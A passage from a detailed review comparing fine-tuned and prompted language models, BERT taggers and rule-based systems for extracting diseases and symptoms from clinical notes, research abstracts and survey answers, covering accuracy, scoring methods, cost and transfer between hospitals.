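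The project also used GPT-5.4 to screen the retrieved abstracts for relevance, which does not require the model to match an annotator's choice of where each disease mention starts and ends. People then checked 1,383 of the abstracts and found that the model had missed 17 of the 772 relevant ones and wrongly accepted 113 others.

### The annotators' rules

Human annotators follow guidelines about what counts as a disease, which words belong to its name and how to separate similar categories. A tagger learns these conventions from thousands of labelled examples. A prompted LLM gets them only from the prompt, so its score partly measures how well the prompt conveys the guidelines.

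Han and colleagues give an extreme example, with 113 categories in their Japanese case reports. Their prompt listed the names of 109 of them without definitions, and names such as "quality_progress-improve-patient" don't make clear which phrases belong under them. The best of nine LLMs without fine-tuning, Google's MedGemma, scored a relaxed F1 of 0.337, while two BERT taggers trained on 1,672 sentences scored 0.836 and 0.841. MedGemma returned about 18 entities per sentence, fewer than half of them correct, where the annotators had marked about 30. A model with 120 billion parameters scored only 0.265. The LLMs would probably have done better with definitions and examples in the prompt.

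Xi and colleagues did write such prompts, for 1,041 texts from the US National Organization for Rare Disorders. Their results, scored by exact match, vary greatly between types of entity:

| F1 | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | BioClinicalBERT tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Other diseases | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
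| Signs | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.541 | 0.538 |
| Symptoms | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.614 | 0.648 |

GPT-4o did best on rare diseases, which usually have distinctive names. It did worse on "other diseases", where it had to list every disease that wasn't rare. In the United States, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. Few texts state how many people have a disease, so the model had to know or guess. It did even worse on symptoms. The guidelines define a sign as something another person can observe, and a symptom as something only the patient can report. Without examples, GPT-4o returned 182 "symptoms" that the annotators had not marked as symptoms, but 101 of them exactly matched phrases marked as signs. Researchers who only want to know what is wrong with the patient might accept most of those 101.

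Adding definitions and rules against frequent mistakes to the prompt raised the F1 for rare diseases from 0.614 to 0.702 but lowered it for signs from 0.392 to 0.278.

The comparison with the tagger is weaker than it looks in the table. Xi and colleagues took the BioClinicalBERT scores from an earlier paper instead of running the tagger themselves. For the prompted LLMs, they reported the best result from all the prompts and numbers of examples they tried on the test texts, which favours the LLMs. The test set also has only 53 symptoms, so the scores in the bottom row are imprecise.

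Findings on how to choose examples also differ. Xi and colleagues got the best results with examples similar to the new text, but Chen and colleagues found that, for disease and chemical names, both GPT models did worse with one similar example than with one fixed example. A team that plans to use examples therefore needs to compare the options on its own labelled data.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning trains an LLM on annotated text, as taggers are trained, and closes most of the gap between them. Chen and colleagues used it to raise LLaMA 2's F1 for disease names from 0.221 to 0.868. A version with extra pretraining on biomedical papers reached only 0.835. Both remained behind the best published tagger and BioBERT, which scored 0.892.

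Hu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on clinical notes. They labelled 1,588 notes from four sources for medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models and a BERT tagger on the combined notes from UT Physicians (a group of clinics in Texas), MTSamples (a collection of sample transcripts) and MIMIC-III (hospital records). They used the fourth source, i2b2, which came from other hospitals, only for testing.

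| Exact F1 by source | Notes for training | LLaMA 3 70B | LLaMA 3 8B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.921 |
| MTSamples | 96 | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.833 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.810 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.872 | 0.852 | 0.798 |

LLaMA led by about one point on the source with plentiful training notes and by over seven points on the unseen source. This is useful to research teams, who often have to run a tool on text unlike its training data. The small LLaMA model (8 billion parameters) kept most of the lead.

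In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model and BERT on only the 25 MIMIC-III notes. LLaMA led by ten points on UT Physicians notes, but by only one point on i2b2 and by almost nothing on the other two sources. So LLMs do not always gain more from small training sets. Adding the 1,388 notes from UT Physicians and MTSamples to the training set raised BERT's score on i2b2 by less than two points and LLaMA's by at least five. LLaMA seems to have been better at applying what it learned from one kind of note to another.

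Hu and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the words that modify each entity, such as those showing that a problem is absent, uncertain or someone else's. Finding these words is much of what identifying assertion status requires. On i2b2, LLaMA 3 70B scored 0.744 and BERT 0.703. BERT found more of the modifiers (77% against 73%), but more of its answers were wrong (35% against 24%). The i2b2 notes contained no problems belonging to another person, so this result doesn't show how the models would handle family history at a new hospital.

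The reference labels had errors too. One person labelled most of the notes alone, and the lead annotator checked one to three files in each batch of about 25. When the researchers examined 40 sentences from each source, they found an annotation error rate of 7.5%, in cases where the models had found entities that the annotators missed. With that many errors in the labels, a one-point difference between two models, as on the UT Physicians notes, is weak evidence that one is better.

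Han and colleagues report the largest gains from fine-tuning. All eight of their LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT taggers, with a relaxed F1 of 0.882 to 0.914 against 0.836 and 0.841. They also led under exact scoring, at 0.840 to 0.880 against 0.764 and 0.803. The smallest LLM, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a relaxed F1 of 0.833 and no advantage over the taggers.

The same eight language models lost their lead when the 900-token output limit cut long answers short, scoring between 0.817 and 0.830, below both taggers. If a comparison does not report its output limit, readers therefore cannot tell whether a tagger scored higher only because the language models' answers were cut short.

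Model size mattered little beyond 13 billion parameters. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 0.907, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 0.914. Medical pretraining did not reliably help either. After fine-tuning, the average difference between a medical model and its general counterpart was below 0.01 in all three pairs compared.

The advantage also varied by category. For the patient's own diseases and symptoms, Med42, one of the large LLMs, scored 0.91 and the clinical BERT tagger 0.79. For denied findings, they were almost equal (0.95 and 0.94). The tagger was better at phrases that record an improvement (0.94 against 0.87). Both did badly on other people's conditions, and Med42 found only 41% of them, so a family-history study could not rely on either.

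The corpus consists of published case reports on rare and hard-to-treat diseases, and authors and editors have polished the text. Han and colleagues say their findings need testing on routine records before hospitals apply them.

It is not clear why fine-tuned LLMs lost to taggers in one study and won in the other two, but the type of text is a more likely reason than the age of the models. Age cannot be the whole reason, because LLaMA 2 13B, which lost on NCBI Disease, beat BERT on all four of the sources that Hu and colleagues used. Biomedical taggers start from encoders pretrained on research papers, and NCBI Disease consists of research abstracts. Clinical notes vary more between authors and sites, so an LLM's broader pretraining may help there. The taggers also differed. The tagger that scored 0.909 on NCBI Disease was trained with an elaborate method that generated extra examples automatically,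 whereas those tested on clinical notes and case reports had standard training.

### Does exact matching treat LLMs unfairly?

Exact matching should lower the scores of prompted LLMs most, because they have not seen how the annotators draw boundaries. For a text on the blood disorder May-Hegglin anomaly, Xi and colleagues show a reference answer that contains the words "inherited, blood platelet disorder". A model that returned "platelet disorder" would get no credit.

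Relaxed matching raises the scores of LLMs without fine-tuning, but not by enough to close the gap with neural taggers. In the tests by Han and colleagues, MedGemma without fine-tuning rose from 0.218 to 0.337, while the better tagger rose from 0.803 to 0.841. Most of the gap remained because the model had missed entities or given them the wrong category. For fine-tuned models, exact scoring can favour the LLM. On the unseen i2b2 notes, LLaMA 3 70B's lead over BERT shrank from 0.074 to 0.036 with relaxed matching, so about half of its advantage there came from marking entity boundaries more exactly.

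Relaxed matching still requires some of the same words. In *Understanding Tradeoffs in Clinical Text Extraction*, Yadav, Tekale and colleagues (2026) also scored meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini extract the diagnoses, procedures and drugs from hospital discharge summaries, then compared its answers with the hospital's coding tables in three ways. Exact matching required the same words. Fuzzy matching accepted any two terms whose spelling was at least 60% similar. In the third method, another LLM, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the terms meant the same thing, with half credit for near matches such as "heart failure" for "chronic heart failure".

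| F1 for GPT-4o-mini, no examples | Exact | Fuzzy | Judged by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.419 |
| Drugs | 0.352 | 0.477 | 0.502 |
| All, including procedures | 0.125 | 0.236 | 0.447 |

The difference is largest for diagnoses, because doctors rarely use the official wording of a diagnosis code. Drug names vary less, so exact matching is less misleading for them. The model found a fair number of diagnoses, even though its exact score for them was 0.019.

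This does not settle whether exact scoring is unfair to LLMs compared with taggers. Yadav and colleagues also fine-tuned a BERT model, which scored 0.201 by exact and 0.608 by fuzzy matching, but they did not have DeepSeek judge its answers. The BERT model also had an advantage in wording because it chose from a fixed list of 1,078 diagnosis labels, taken from the same coding tables as the reference, instead of marking words in the text. Its fuzzy score may also be too high. "Hypothyroidism" and "hyperthyroidism" are opposite conditions, but the fuzzy rule would accept one for the other because their spelling is 87% similar.

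The coding tables are also a flawed reference. They can include diagnoses that the discharge summary never mentions and omit others that it mentions, so a tool that reads only the summary could not score perfectly against them. The LLM judge is unproven because the researchers did not compare its verdicts with human judgements of the same answers.

A fairer comparison would have people, or a judge model that people have checked, assess both tools' answers by the same rule. For phenotyping, the simplest way is to convert both sets of answers to disease codes and compare the codes. Until researchers do this with current models, the size of the LLMs' disadvantage is uncertain. Exact matching exaggerates it, but the errors that remain under relaxed matching show that some of it is real.

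### Speed, energy and cost

Even when a fine-tuned LLM is more accurate, a tagger may be the better choice for a large collection of text. Hu and colleagues measured the difference in speed and energy use on the same type of GPU, using two for the largest model and one for the others:

| | BERT | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, GPU hours | 97 | 39 | 274 |
| Fine-tuning, energy (kWh) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 101.2 |
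| Average time per test note (seconds) | 1.7 | 8.9 | 45.3 |
| Energy for 175 test notes (kWh) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The researchers report that LLaMA was 5 to 28 times slower than BERT. In their own timings, the gap was larger for the shortest notes, the MTSamples transcripts, which took LLaMA 3 70B 1,142 seconds and BERT 22, a ratio of about 51. Fine-tuning the small LLaMA model took less time and energy than training BERT because it needed only two passes through the training notes, compared with 20 for BERT.

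At these speeds, processing a million notes would take BERT about 20 days, LLaMA 3 8B about 100 days and LLaMA 3 70B almost a year and a half. They would use roughly 170, 800 and 4,600 kWh respectively. More GPUs would shorten the time but not reduce the energy. Newer hardware and software would change the totals, though a tagger would probably still take much less time and energy. Hu and colleagues recommend LLMs for sites with few labelled notes and BERT for sites with plenty, where LLaMA added only about one point.

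Teams that use a commercial LLM pay by the token. At April 2025 prices, Xi and colleagues paid about 0.19 cents per text for GPT-4o without examples and 0.64 cents with four examples in the prompt. The examples raised the F1 for rare diseases from 0.702 to 0.760, but spending more than about one cent per text brought almost no further gain. Each type of entity needed a separate request, so extracting all four types cost about four times as much.

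LLMs may score below their best when researchers limit reasoning to save money and time. *Clinical named entity recognition in the Portuguese language* (2026), which compared BERT taggers with prompted LLMs, tested the GPT-5 models at the minimal reasoning setting for this reason and tried higher settings only with the full-size GPT-5.

Survey answers take much less computing to process than hospital notes. Even at the price of GPT-4o with four examples in the prompt, marking one type of entity in 100,000 answers would cost about $640, and probably less because the answers are so short. For a questionnaire of that size, accuracy and privacy are likely to matter more than computing costs.

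## Do language models beat rules at reading patient records?

The strongest LLMs usually match or beat rules, but small ones often do worse. Rules that developers have spent months fitting to one hospital's notes can do as well on those notes as GPT-4. Ready-made rules that nobody has adapted to the task do worse, and rules can lose a lot of accuracy on notes from another doctor or hospital.

In most of these comparisons, a tool only has to decide whether a note or patient has a given feature, not mark the exact words, so LLMs don't lose points for the boundary errors that lower their scores in tagging.

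### Studies in which rules scored higher

Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, built one rule-based and three LLM pipelines to find selected signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects many organs. They developed all four on one specialist's notes, tested them on a second specialist's notes, and then adjusted them to the second specialist's vocabulary. After this adjustment, the rule-based pipeline had higher F1 scores than the LLM pipelines on both specialists' notes. One doctor writing about one disease probably uses a limited vocabulary, which a developer can list almost completely.

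*A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) compares BioMedICUS, the University of Minnesota's rule-based system, with two LLaMA models that the researchers fine-tuned on notes from 351 patients. BioMedICUS searches notes for UMLS terms and detects negation and section headings. The tools had to decide whether each note reported, denied or did not mention each of 14 COVID-19 symptoms. One test set came from Minnesota patients with lingering symptoms, and the other from Mayo Clinic patients with acute COVID-19.

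| Macro F1 | BioMedICUS | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, reported symptoms | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Minnesota, denied symptoms | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mayo Clinic, reported symptoms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Mayo Clinic, denied symptoms | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The rows for denied symptoms are averages of the 14 published scores. Unlike the F1 scores in earlier sections, all these figures appear to average the F1 for notes with a symptom and the F1 for notes without it, because a tool that never reports a symptom gets about 0.50 in the published tables. LLaMA 2 was therefore almost useless on the Mayo Clinic notes. On the Minnesota notes, LLaMA 3 beat BioMedICUS for only three of the 14 denied symptoms, so the scores don't support Thakkar and colleagues' claim that it was the best tool for them.

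The LLMs in this study were at a disadvantage because the researchers trained mainly the final layer of each model, and the training labels for the acute COVID-19 notes came from one annotator. Only 77% of LLaMA 2's answers to a prompt had a consistent structure before fine-tuning, compared with 100% afterwards. But once the researchers had corrected the format by hand, the original model was about as accurate as the fine-tuned one. It did better on nausea (0.71 against 0.65) and worse on chest pain (0.71 against 0.74). University policy prohibited cloud-based LLMs, so the study could not include GPT-4.

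BioMedICUS and the LLMs also missed different symptoms. On the Mayo Clinic notes, BioMedICUS missed 28% of reported fevers and the LLMs 54%. On the Minnesota notes, BioMedICUS missed 44% of reported diarrhoea and the LLMs 22%. The LLMs recognised "increase in temperature" as fever, but BioMedICUS did not because the phrase was not in its vocabulary.

Rules can also do well on text that patients write themselves. People with diabetes in an Austrian telehealth programme can add free-text notes to the readings they send in. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026) extracted physical activity rather than disease from these German notes, but the notes are short and informal, like many survey answers. They wrote 54 patterns for types of activity and gave the same task to Mistral 7B, a small LLM they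 could run on their own computers. The test set contained 1,000 notes from 112 patients whose notes they had not used to develop the patterns.

The rule-based patterns reached an F1 of 0.96 for detecting that a note named an activity, while Mistral reached 0.74. For distances, the patterns scored 0.99 and Mistral scored 0.66. Patients wrote most numbers in a regular form, which suits patterns. Mistral turned "6, 73 Km" into 673, and it inferred cycling from a note that contained only a distance and a time.

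Wiesmüller and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only on 100 invented notes because they could not justify sending real ones to an outside provider. It scored 0.86 for activity types, below the patterns (0.96) and Mistral (0.91). This is poor evidence against GPT-4.1, because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Mistral and used Mistral to generate the notes. Five of GPT-4.1's six misses were housework or gardening, which the examples in the prompt did not include, so one more line in the prompt might have fixed most of them.

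#### Labels with few examples

Rules have an advantage when a label is rare, because a developer can write a pattern such as "father had cancer" without seeing it in a note, while a neural model has to learn the wording from examples. Dong, Delange and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records*, compared the two approaches at Rennes University Hospital in France. They trained CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model, to sort whole sentences by whether a condition was present, absent or not stated. For family history of cancer, which only seven of the 12,119 labelled sentences recorded, CamemBERT had an average macro F1 of 0.73 and hand-written rules had 0.94.

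The researchers labelled the sentences in two rounds and tested CamemBERT after each, so its scores can be set against the number of examples:

| Label | Examples, round 1 | F1 | Examples, both rounds | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family history of cancer, present | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.55 |
| High blood pressure, absent | 8 | 0 | 38 | 0.85 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, present | 22 | 0 | 388 | 0.99 |
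| Heart failure, present | 46 | 0.24 | 229 | 0.90 |
| Smoking, present | 75 | 0.78 | 721 | 0.93 |

CamemBERT performed very well after training on a few hundred examples, and it beat the rules for smoking and heart failure. Mistral's larger Mixtral model, prompted with examples, generally scored between CamemBERT and the rules.

The rules' score of 0.94 for family history is uncertain because the data contained only seven positive sentences. The researchers split the sentences into three parts and tested on each in turn, so each test had only two or three positive sentences, and one mistake could change the result considerably. Keyword rules had also helped to choose which sentences people labelled, and all seven positive sentences came from that selection. A further 1,200 sentences that the researchers picked at random contained none. The test may therefore have left out sentences in which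 doctors described family history in words that the rules did not cover.

### Studies in which LLMs matched or beat rules

Hier and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the most recent LLM in these comparisons, on 100 notes about patients with multiple sclerosis. They gave it the human annotators' written definitions of the 17 features, but no worked examples. They compared it with ClinPhen, Doc2Hpo and PhenoSnap, which search for terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology. They also tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and BioClinical ModernBERT, an encoder that they trained on 80 notes at a time.

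| Macro average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 2 (senior neurologist) | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.734 | 0.921 | 0.801 |
| Annotator 1 (pre-medical student) | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| ClinPhen | 0.723 | 0.587 | 0.621 |
| PhenoSnap | 0.555 | 0.762 | 0.608 |
| Doc2Hpo | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.586 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 0.156 | 0.238 | 0.174 |

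ClinPhen was nearly as precise as GPT-5.2 but missed far more features. The ontology tools did best on features with distinctive names, such as tremor and dysarthria (slurred speech). They had more trouble with weakness, falls and walking difficulty, which doctors describe in many ways. For example, the only evidence of walking difficulty in a note may be the phrase "uses a cane", which an ontology search will miss.

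This comparison was less favourable to the rules than the ones in Minnesota and Austria. Nobody wrote rules for these 17 features. The researchers ran the ontology tools unmodified, then sorted by hand the 382 different terms the tools returned, assigning 147 to a feature and discarding the rest. The tools also failed to produce usable output for some notes, and the researchers did not investigate why. If those notes counted as misses, the tools' reported recall is too low. Adding "cane" and "walker" to a dictionary could probably recover some of the missed walking problems.

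GPT-5.2 scored between the two human annotators, even though the reference standard came from their own labels, which favoured them. Its macro F1 ranged only from 0.590 to 0.638 when the researchers changed the temperature or the length of the instructions, but they tested this on just 10 notes.

The review of GPT-5.2's 83 apparent false positives found that 45 were probably valid, which also affects the comparison with rules. The reviewers read the words the model quoted as evidence and the surrounding text. One probably valid finding came from a note containing "spastic paraparesis" (stiff, weak legs), which supports both weakness and spasticity. Of the 38 remaining errors, 12 were weak inferences, such as counting "on waiting list for therapist" as a psychiatric symptom. Negation errors were the largest group, although simple rules handle phrases such as "No ataxia" well.

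Hier and colleagues did not review the other tools' false positives in this way. The ontology tools may have found some of the 45 findings that the annotators missed, in which case the tools' published precision is too low. Correcting the reference standard would also add findings that these tools missed, which would lower their recall. The size of GPT-5.2's lead is therefore uncertain, but a gap of 0.18 in macro F1 is unlikely to disappear.

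#### A closer contest on Crohn's disease

*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-matched comparison. It used the records of 584 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Doctors classify the disease's behaviour by whether it has caused strictures (narrowed sections of gut) or fistulas and abscesses (abnormal passages and pockets of pus). They record disease around the anus separately. The researchers extracted this classification and the age at diagnosis, first with rules and then with GPT-4.

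The researchers developed both methods on one set of notes and tested them on another. The rules combined text patterns with a search for UMLS terms. This system was not purely rule-based, because they used a BERT model to detect negation after it made fewer errors than the rule-based detector they tried. GPT-4's prompt contained slightly shortened annotation guidelines and three worked examples.

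| F1 | Rules, per note | GPT-4, per note | Rules, per patient | GPT-4, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictures, fistulas or abscesses | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Disease around the anus | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

On single notes, the rules and GPT-4 were almost equal for complications, but GPT-4 was clearly better for age at diagnosis. Doctors record this age in several ways, such as a year of diagnosis or "Crohn's for 12 years", and the software has to work it out from the date of the note. The rules found 78% of the ages and GPT-4 found all of them.

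Both methods did much worse per patient than per note. One reason is that false positives accumulate across a patient's notes, and the rules labelled each patient with the most severe complication found in any note. More than half of the patients the rules marked as having strictures, fistulas or abscesses did not have them according to the reference standard (precision 0.48). GPT-4's higher precision (0.68) put it ahead of the rules per patient, though it had no lead per note.

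The patient-level scores are probably too low for both methods. The reference labels came from the complete hospital record, but the software had no endoscopy or pathology reports. Among patients with a known complication, the rules found no sign of it in the available notes of 15, and GPT-4 found none in those of 12. In a few other cases, the software correctly reported no complication and the reference label was wrong, probably because the record mentioned one only after the patient had joined the study.

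GPT-4 gave an age at diagnosis for every patient, but 41% of these ages were off by more than a year. The rules gave an age for fewer patients, but those ages were more often right (precision 0.70). The rules might be the better choice for a study that can handle missing values, even though their F1 was lower.

#### A larger gap on coded records

Neves, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot learning for clinical phenotyping*, report a much larger lead for an LLM. They asked GPT-4o which of 20 chronic conditions each of 1,000 patients in a Lisbon hospital had. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for a dictionary of codes, drugs and laboratory values. The abstract gives the rule-based method a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.36, but those figures are for a simpler method that used only diagnosis codes. The dictionary's precision and recall were both 0.65.

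This result is weak evidence about how well LLMs read doctors' notes, because the LLM did not read any. The researchers generated its input from the text descriptions of each patient's codes, so the input had no misspellings, abbreviations or negated diagnoses. The dictionary found no patients with an irregular heartbeat or an enlarged prostate, whereas GPT-4o found 50 and 82 respectively. Both conditions are common, so the dictionary probably lacked working entries for them, which a developer could have added.

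The reference standard also had a weakness. A physician reviewed every case in which any two methods disagreed, about 16% of the total, but only 100 of the cases in which they all agreed, so the researchers would usually have counted a mistake shared by every method as correct.

### Does accuracy survive a change of doctor or hospital?

A tool that works on the notes its developers used to build it may fail elsewhere, because doctors use different abbreviations and hospitals use different templates. *External validation* checks for this by testing the tool on text from a place, author or period not included in the development data.

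Kaster and colleagues measured the effect of the smallest such change, from one physician to another in the same specialty. Before they adapted the pipelines to the second physician's terms, the rules' F1 fell by 8.8% and the three LLMs' F1 fell by 4.4% to 5.1%. The rules regained their lead after the adaptation, but hundreds of people write records in a large hospital, and refining rules for each one would be impractical. The study also compared only one pair of physicians, and another pair might have differed more or less.

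Patel, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models outperform traditional natural language processing methods*, found a far larger loss of accuracy between two universities. They extracted three symptoms of inflammatory bowel disease: abdominal pain, diarrhoea and blood in the stool. Their traditional models combined expert-written rules with machine learning on notes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). On 50 test notes from UCSF, these models were right for 80% to 92% of notes, depending on the symptom, and GPT-4 for 88% to 96%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 250 notes from Stanford University, the traditional models fell to 61–62%, while GPT-4 stayed at about 90% or higher.

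| At Stanford | Notes with the symptom | Accuracy of always answering "absent" | Recall, traditional | Recall, GPT-4 | Recall, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 30% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Diarrhoea | 44% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Blood in stool | 25% | 75% | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

At Stanford, the traditional models were less accurate on abdominal pain and blood in the stool than a program that always answers "absent", and they found at most about a third of the cases. Using prompts that the researchers had written for GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 did about as well as GPT-4.

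Part of this collapse may come from the format of the notes. The researchers had cut the UCSF notes down to the section on the patient's recent history wherever they could, but they gave the tools whole Stanford notes to test how they performed without local preparation. Whole notes contain past symptoms, standard checklists and advice, which a model trained on short extracts has not learned to ignore. Cutting down the Stanford notes in the same way might have restored some of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 handled the change to whole notes, which is a practical advantage for teams that collect notes from many hospitals.

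GPT-4 often recorded mild, infrequent or improving pain as absent. Both LLMs also made arithmetic mistakes when a doctor gave separate morning and evening stool counts. Patel and colleagues disclose that Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, partly funded the study.

*Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test of GPT-4, covering 11 symptoms of respiratory infection in emergency department notes. The researchers chose their prompts using 103 notes from Boston Children's Hospital and tested the best ones on another 202 notes from there, where GPT-4 had a pooled F1 of 0.914. They then ran it without changes on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana, which treated patients of any age, and it scored 0.940.

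This is good evidence that a prompt can be reused at another hospital, but the study did not test how well rules would have done. Its baseline was the ICD-10 codes recorded when patients left the department. These had an F1 of 0.451 in Boston and 0.269 in Indiana, because staff often don't code symptoms. The researchers ran cTAKES, the rule-based system described earlier, to choose a sample of notes with enough cases of each symptom, but they did not compare its accuracy with GPT-4's. This selection may also have made the task easier, since it favoured notes with words that cTAKES recognises.

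A rule-based system can work well on notes from a second institution where an LLM does poorly. For reported symptoms, BioMedICUS scored 0.70 on the Minnesota notes and 0.75 on the Mayo Clinic notes. LLaMA 3 also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, but LLaMA 2 fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the LLMs' poorer results at the Mayo Clinic to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned peculiarities of the Minnesota notes. That explanation fits LLaMA 2 better than LLaMA 3, whose score rose.

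How much a tool has learned from one site may matter more than whether it is an LLM. BioMedICUS relies on the UMLS, a vocabulary that is not specific to one hospital, and a prompt for GPT-4 contains general definitions. The traditional models at UCSF and the fine-tuned LLaMA models were trained on local notes, so they probably learned local habits. Fine-tuning does not necessarily prevent transfer, though. In span tagging, LLaMA models trained on several sources handled notes from new hospitals better than BERT did.

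### How much work did each side get?

The amount of tuning explains many of the differences between these studies:

| Study | Work on the rules | Work on the LLM | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaster and colleagues | Refined for each physician | Refined for each physician | Rules |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Existing system from the same university | Small models, light fine-tuning | Rules |
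| Wiesmüller and colleagues | 54 patterns for activity types alone | Several prompts for a small model | Rules |
| Schmidt and colleagues | About two and a half months | About a day | Level on complications, GPT-4 on age |
| Patel and colleagues | Nearly two years | Three months | Level at UCSF, GPT-4 at Stanford |
| Hier and colleagues | None for this task | Prompt with the annotators' definitions | GPT-5.2 |
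| Neves and colleagues | One dictionary, with gaps | One prompt | GPT-4o |

Rules scored higher than the LLM only where someone had fitted them closely to the task or spent years developing the system. Otherwise, the LLM had a clear lead.

The development times from New York and California are the most useful figures for a team choosing a method. Schmidt and colleagues spent about two months of full-time work on the rules for complications, including selecting UMLS terms, and two more weeks on the rules for age at diagnosis. The prompt for GPT-4 took about a day and gave similar or better results. Patel and colleagues needed nearly two years to build and test their traditional models, but three months to write prompts.

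These figures leave out some of the work behind the prompts. Schmidt and colleagues could write theirs in a day partly because they copied in shortened annotation guidelines from earlier studies of Crohn's disease. They also had labelled development notes for refining the prompt. A team starting with a new disease would first have to define it, and would need labelled notes to test the prompt. Rules would require both as well, so prompts still save work.

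Training a neural model can also be quick if the labelling task is simple. Dong and colleagues needed 8 to 30 hours per condition, including two rounds of labelling by medical specialists but not the time to build the software. The rules for Crohn's disease took much longer, but the conditions in Dong and colleagues' study were also simpler. Their annotators averaged 1.2 to 2.9 seconds per sentence because they chose one label for the whole sentence instead of marking the words.

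Rules run faster than LLMs once they are written. Wiesmüller and colleagues estimate that their patterns needed less than 1% of the time Mistral took. At Rennes, Mixtral needed 12 to 24 seconds per sentence and CamemBERT about a tenth of a second. Different software later cut Mixtral's time to 0.2 seconds, so a slow first trial of an LLM may be due more to the installation than to the model.

#### Small models and large models

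The size of the LLM matters as much as the effort put into the rules. Hospitals that do not let notes leave their own computers often use small models, and these did not reliably beat rules. Mistral 7B did worse than the Austrian patterns, and both LLaMA models did worse than BioMedICUS. In Lisbon, the smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the incomplete dictionary and 0.77 for the largest Llama model (405 billion). As an exception, Llama 3.1 8B beat the unadapted ontology tools on the notes about multiple sclerosis.

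Most of these models are also old. GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 date from 2024 or earlier, and only Hier and colleagues tested an LLM from late 2025. Newer LLMs, including small ones, are more capable, so the results in favour of rules may not hold for current models, especially where rules won because a small LLM made mistakes with numbers or output formats.

#### The size of the tests

Several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance with so few notes. On the 50 test notes from UCSF, GPT-4 was right about abdominal pain in 96% and the traditional model in 92%, a difference of two notes. A tool that gets 46 of 50 notes right could have a true accuracy between about 81% and 97%. Patel and colleagues' 250 notes from Stanford are more informative, and a gap of 30 percentage points in that sample is far too large to be due to chance.

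Rare features make the problem worse, even with more notes. In the multiple sclerosis study, each annotator marked hyperreflexia in at most five notes and weakness in about 40, but the two features count equally towards the macro average. One or two errors on a rare feature can therefore noticeably shift a tool's overall score, so GPT-5.2's lead of 0.02 over the student annotator should count as a tie.

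The Mayo Clinic test set in Thakkar and colleagues' study contained 148 notes from only 10 patients, with up to 20 notes each. Notes about one patient tend to repeat the same symptoms in the same words, so a tool that misreads one note is likely to misread several. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how the tools would do on other Mayo Clinic patients.

A small test can also make a tool look as good as a person. Schmidt and colleagues found no significant difference between the agreement of two human annotators and either tool's agreement with the final labels, and describe the tools as not inferior. But the comparison with humans used only 50 notes, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. To show that a tool is as good as a person, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then label enough notes to rule out a larger one.

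## How well do the methods work on survey answers?

Few studies have tested these methods on survey answers, and they don't show that LLMs beat neural taggers at finding diseases. In the most relevant study, a pilot, Beeri and colleagues ran BERN2 on questionnaires from the ORIGINS birth cohort. They checked only 100 survey records. BERN2 was right on about 79% of the items they checked, and adding LLMs barely changed that figure. Other researchers have coded open answers about medicines, motives and university life. Their results show what makes survey answers hard to code, but provide little evidence about disease labels.

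### The ORIGINS pilot

ORIGINS collects questionnaires on lifestyle, environment and child health. Beeri and colleagues extracted 57,785 survey records and aimed to attach a MeSH code to every disease named in them. They converted the text to lower case, expanded acronyms and corrected spelling, then ran the disease part of BERN2. They used the neural network BioSyn to choose every code because it had looked better than BERN2's rules in an informal comparison.

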